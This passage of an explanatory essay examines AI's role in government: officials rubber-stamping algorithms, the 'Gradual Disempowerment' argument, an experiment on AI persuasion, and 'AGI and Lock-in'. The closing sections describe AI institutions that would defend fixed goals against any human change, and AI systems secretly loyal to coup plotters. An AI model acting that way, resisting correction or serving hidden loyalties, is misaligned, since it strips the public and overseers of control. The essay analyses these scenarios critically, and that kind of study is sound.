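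The hotline workers may have done better than the radiologists because they knew things the program didn't, such as what the caller had said. The radiologists were looking at the same picture that the AI had supposedly analysed. An official who approves the congestion charge is more like the radiologists, since she sees only the traffic counts that went into the model. The council could help her notice mistakes by sending her out to look at the streets.

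Officials may also be no more likely to follow doubtful advice from a machine than from a person. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants. Participants saw a prediction alongside other information that should have made them doubt it. They followed the prediction about as often when it came from an algorithm as when it came from a human expert. In the second experiment, they were more likely to follow a prediction from either source if it matched a stereotype about a group. The third experiment, which used civil servants, didn't find this bias.

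Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect that a recent scandal had made the civil servants wary. The Dutch authorities had used automated systems to check childcare benefit claims and had falsely accused more than 20,000 families of fraud. The affair contributed to the government's resignation in 2021. Sorota, in *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI*, uses it to illustrate how decisions pass from officials to machines. Overworked officials welcome a recommendation that looks objective. The recommendation becomes the default and then the rule. Eventually officials seldom override the machine, partly because the office discourages it and partly because they have forgotten how.

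Sorota's account fits the behaviour of the Polish clerks who questioned fewer than 1 per cent of an AI's recommendations. The account doesn't show that passing decisions to machines is irreversible, since the Dutch government fell and its civil servants seem to have become more careful. But by then thousands of families had faced years of false accusations.

All of these studies are about mistakes, but a political decision may not contain any. If the model's tariff charges commuters more than residents, the official may check the arithmetic, find no errors and approve it. She has done her job well, but nobody has considered whether commuters should pay more.

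A human check can also make people accept a machine they would otherwise have resisted. Crootof cites an experimental study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Ezra Waldman in which people considered automated decisions less legitimate, but the difference disappeared when the researchers added human oversight. People in Starke and Lünich's experiment also rated the process about as highly when politicians passed an AI's budget as when politicians did everything themselves. People are right to feel reassured if the overseer catches mistakes. But if she signs everything, they stop objecting even though the machine is still making the decisions. Green adds that agencies and the companies that supply them can then avoid responsibility for the harm their algorithms do.

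He proposes checking the institution before relying on an individual official to oversee the algorithm. An agency would first have to show that the algorithm was appropriate for the decision and give evidence that its planned human oversight would work. The public would then review this case democratically, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only if the public approved. This would give people a proposal to vote on before a machine took over. But an official who read every file in the first year might read none in the tenth, so the public would need to repeat the review.

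### States that need their citizens less

If a machine made decisions that people hated, they could protest, go on strike or vote for somebody else. Fagan's second claim assumes that governments would then have to listen. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that AI could take away much of the reason to. For governments, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. States serve their citizens partly because of elections and partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, staff offices and fight.
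2. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in most of these roles.
3. Governments and companies that refuse to use it fall behind those that do.
4. States therefore come to depend less on their citizens, and ignoring them becomes less costly.
5. Elections may continue, but they have less influence on what the state does.
6. If the same thing happens in the economy and in culture, people lose the means to reverse it.

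Taxes show the fourth step most clearly. Suppose a government collects 100 in taxes, of which 80 comes from people's work. A strike by a quarter of the workforce costs it 20. If AI companies later do most of the work and pay most of the tax, so that only 10 comes from people's work, the same strike costs 2.5, and the government can afford to wait until the strikers give up.

Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a "rentier state", which lives on income such as oil revenue. A rentier state needs little tax from its citizens, so they take less part in politics, and it can use its money to keep the army and the elite loyal.

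Governments have another reason to be careful, because soldiers and police come from the population and can stand aside during an uprising or refuse to fire on the public. Automated forces might do neither, and AI surveillance could let a government stop a protest before it began. The law would also help people less if AI wrote and interpreted so much of it that they couldn't follow it without another AI.

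All of this could happen without an AI seizing power, and with each system doing just what its owner asked. Politicians would still hold office and choose between policies, but they would ask AI which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law meant. The AI would never have gone beyond the first two steps on the scale of machine involvement.

Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that one part of society could fix problems in another. If people lost their wages, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. But citizens would then depend on the state for their living, and the state would no longer need them for revenue, which would give it more power over them.

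Pensioners are an awkward case for this argument. They pay little tax on work, they don't serve in the army, and a strike by them would cause little disruption. Yet politicians in most democracies are careful not to upset them, because they vote. This suggests that elections can protect people whom the state doesn't otherwise need. A defender of the argument could reply that working people support pensioners because they have ageing parents and expect to grow old themselves. Nobody knows how well the vote would protect people if hardly anyone worked.

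The evidence from oil is mixed too. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over long periods instead of comparing oil states with other countries at one time. They found that countries didn't become more authoritarian as they relied more on oil and minerals. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is. A country with strong institutions might likewise stay democratic while AI took over its economy. But even oil states need human officials and soldiers, so their history can't show what would happen to a state that needed neither.

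*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. It challenges what it sees as their shared assumption, that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people gradually lose power. The assumption does seem doubtful, because AI companies need customers, electricity and permission to build, and a country where millions of people had lost their wages might provide less of all three. Voters could also use their power early on, while they still had most of it, for example to ban automated police.

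Kulveit and colleagues think people wouldn't necessarily notice what was happening and act together to stop it. Economic growth could hide their loss of influence, and competition would put those who resisted at a disadvantage. A country that banned automated police would be safe from its own government's machines, but if it also refused automated weapons, it would be weaker than a neighbour that adopted them. Such competition is a good reason to expect pressure to automate, but it is little guide to how fast the change would come or whether it would be complete. A government that needed its citizens half as much would still need them, and people who lost some influence might still be able to regain some of it.

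### Changing the minds of those who resist

People might also stop resisting because an AI had talked them out of it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, and the University of Oxford have studied how persuasive AI now is. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first released as a preprint in June 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants who were the targets of persuasion.

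In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then discussed it in writing, usually for about 14 minutes, with an AI or a human who was trying to persuade them, and rated it again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The human persuaders ranged from ordinary people to debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and the best of them could win up to £1,000.

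| Persuader | Preparation | Change in agreement, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | Issues a week in advance | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, with a tool based on the AI | 9.7 |
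| AI | Instructions to provide information | About 13 |

The coaching tool let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They used more facts afterwards but still lost. None of the 275 humans in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI's average.

The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from how much information it can supply. A debater's typical message had 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while the AI produced 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a human, the number of factual claims in its conversations fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters.

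Accurate and inaccurate claims persuaded people about equally well, and people hardly noticed the difference. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of only 0.05 with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). This also matters for human oversight, because an official who asked an AI to justify its recommendation might find a false answer as convincing as a true one.

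In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI increased the average gift by 21 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity increased it by 7 pence. So the AI could change what people did with small amounts of money as well as what they said.

Most of the effect wore off. In September 2026 the researchers recontacted people from the first three experiments, five to ten months after their conversations. Among the 2,782 who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. When the researchers gave people a second chance to donate, about four and a half months after the fourth experiment, they found no lasting effect from either the AI or the human persuaders.

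Nobody in these experiments tried to persuade people to let a machine govern them. But if similar conversations could weaken opposition to a model that set the congestion charge, a supporter of the model could time them for the week before a vote. An effect of only two points ten months later would hardly matter if the council had already signed the contract. People who talk to a chatbot every day might also hear the same case many times. However, the participants had chosen to take a paid online survey, and a driver who doesn't care about the charge may not read 300 words about it.

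Opponents could use the same AI, and a small residents' group would probably gain more from cheap help making its case than a city with its own press office would. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that equal access would still leave power with the companies that build the systems, because they decide which positions their models can be used to argue for. The same company might sell the city its pricing model and run the chatbot that residents ask whether the price is fair.

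### Goals that nobody could change

In everything so far, people could still take their power back, even if it would be expensive or they no longer wanted to. One of Jon Elster's reasons for doubting that a constitution can bind a society was that a society has no outside enforcer. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), which Forethought, a research organisation, lists among its articles, that advanced AI could be such an enforcer. By AGI, or artificial general intelligence, they mean AI that can do the relevant work at least as well as people can. Their argument has three main steps:

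1. People could store a detailed description of their goals without losing any of it.
2. They could build institutions out of AGI that would reliably pursue those goals.
3. If such an institution had overwhelming economic and military power, it could defend itself against anyone who wanted to change the goals.

They conclude that it could keep pursuing the same goals for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years. They claim only that this would be technically possible, not that anyone will do it.

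The first step relies on a standard method for protecting digital data. Suppose the founders keep three copies of the number 800, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of damage in a year. Once a year the institution compares the copies and replaces any that differs from the other two. It can lose the number only if at least two copies fail in the same year, which has about a 3 in a million chance of happening. With five copies, at least three would have to fail, and the chance drops to about 1 in 100 million. Human institutions have no comparable way to copy their members' aims, so when a dictator dies, his successor wants something else.

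A stored number doesn't settle what counts as a car, as the earlier problems with frozen models showed. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman don't expect the founders to foresee every question. The institution could preserve minds that understood the founders' aims, perhaps as AI systems or computer copies of human brains, and consult them when something new came up. It could also return to a stored version of itself if its own aims began to drift.

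In the third step, automated police and soldiers would obey every order that served the institution's goals, as Kulveit and colleagues fear. People who wanted a revolution would have no human soldiers to win over.

This argument contradicts the premise on which Fagan's impossibility claim ultimately rests, that there will always be later people who can change the law or overthrow whoever enforces it. Most of the argument about updates still holds, because the world would change and something would have to adapt to it, but the AI would do this itself. It might raise the charge, redraw the boundary of the centre or replace its own code, always in pursuit of the founders' goals. The founders wouldn't have chosen each result in advance, but no human could alter any of them.

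Whether this would count as full pre-commitment depends on whether the AI is itself a "later body able to change the rule". It would have the power to drop the 800, but its designers would have built it never to use that power. Similarly, Ulysses' crew could have untied him at any time.

The argument makes a large assumption, that the founders can give an AGI the goals they intend. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield regard errors in stated objectives as largely unavoidable. Copying doesn't correct these errors. If the original description left out floods, all five copies do too. A preserved mind might notice the omission, but only if the founders had built one that understood what they cared about.

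Someone would also have to obtain overwhelming power. The world's strongest countries could agree to create the institution together, though they have struggled to agree on much smaller things. A small group could instead take control by force. *Here Are The Pathways*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists several ways AI might help, including systems secretly loyal to whoever planned the coup. It calls this threat newly formulated and convincing, but notes that there has been little empirical work on it.

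If all of these assumptions held, full pre-commitment would be possible, and Fagan's claim would be true only of the technology that people have had so far. If the founders got the AI's power right but not its goals, it would enforce aims that nobody had chosen, and people would be unable to stop it. Machines would have gone beyond an assisting role, but the founders wouldn't have committed anyone to their decision, because the AI would be carrying out a different one.
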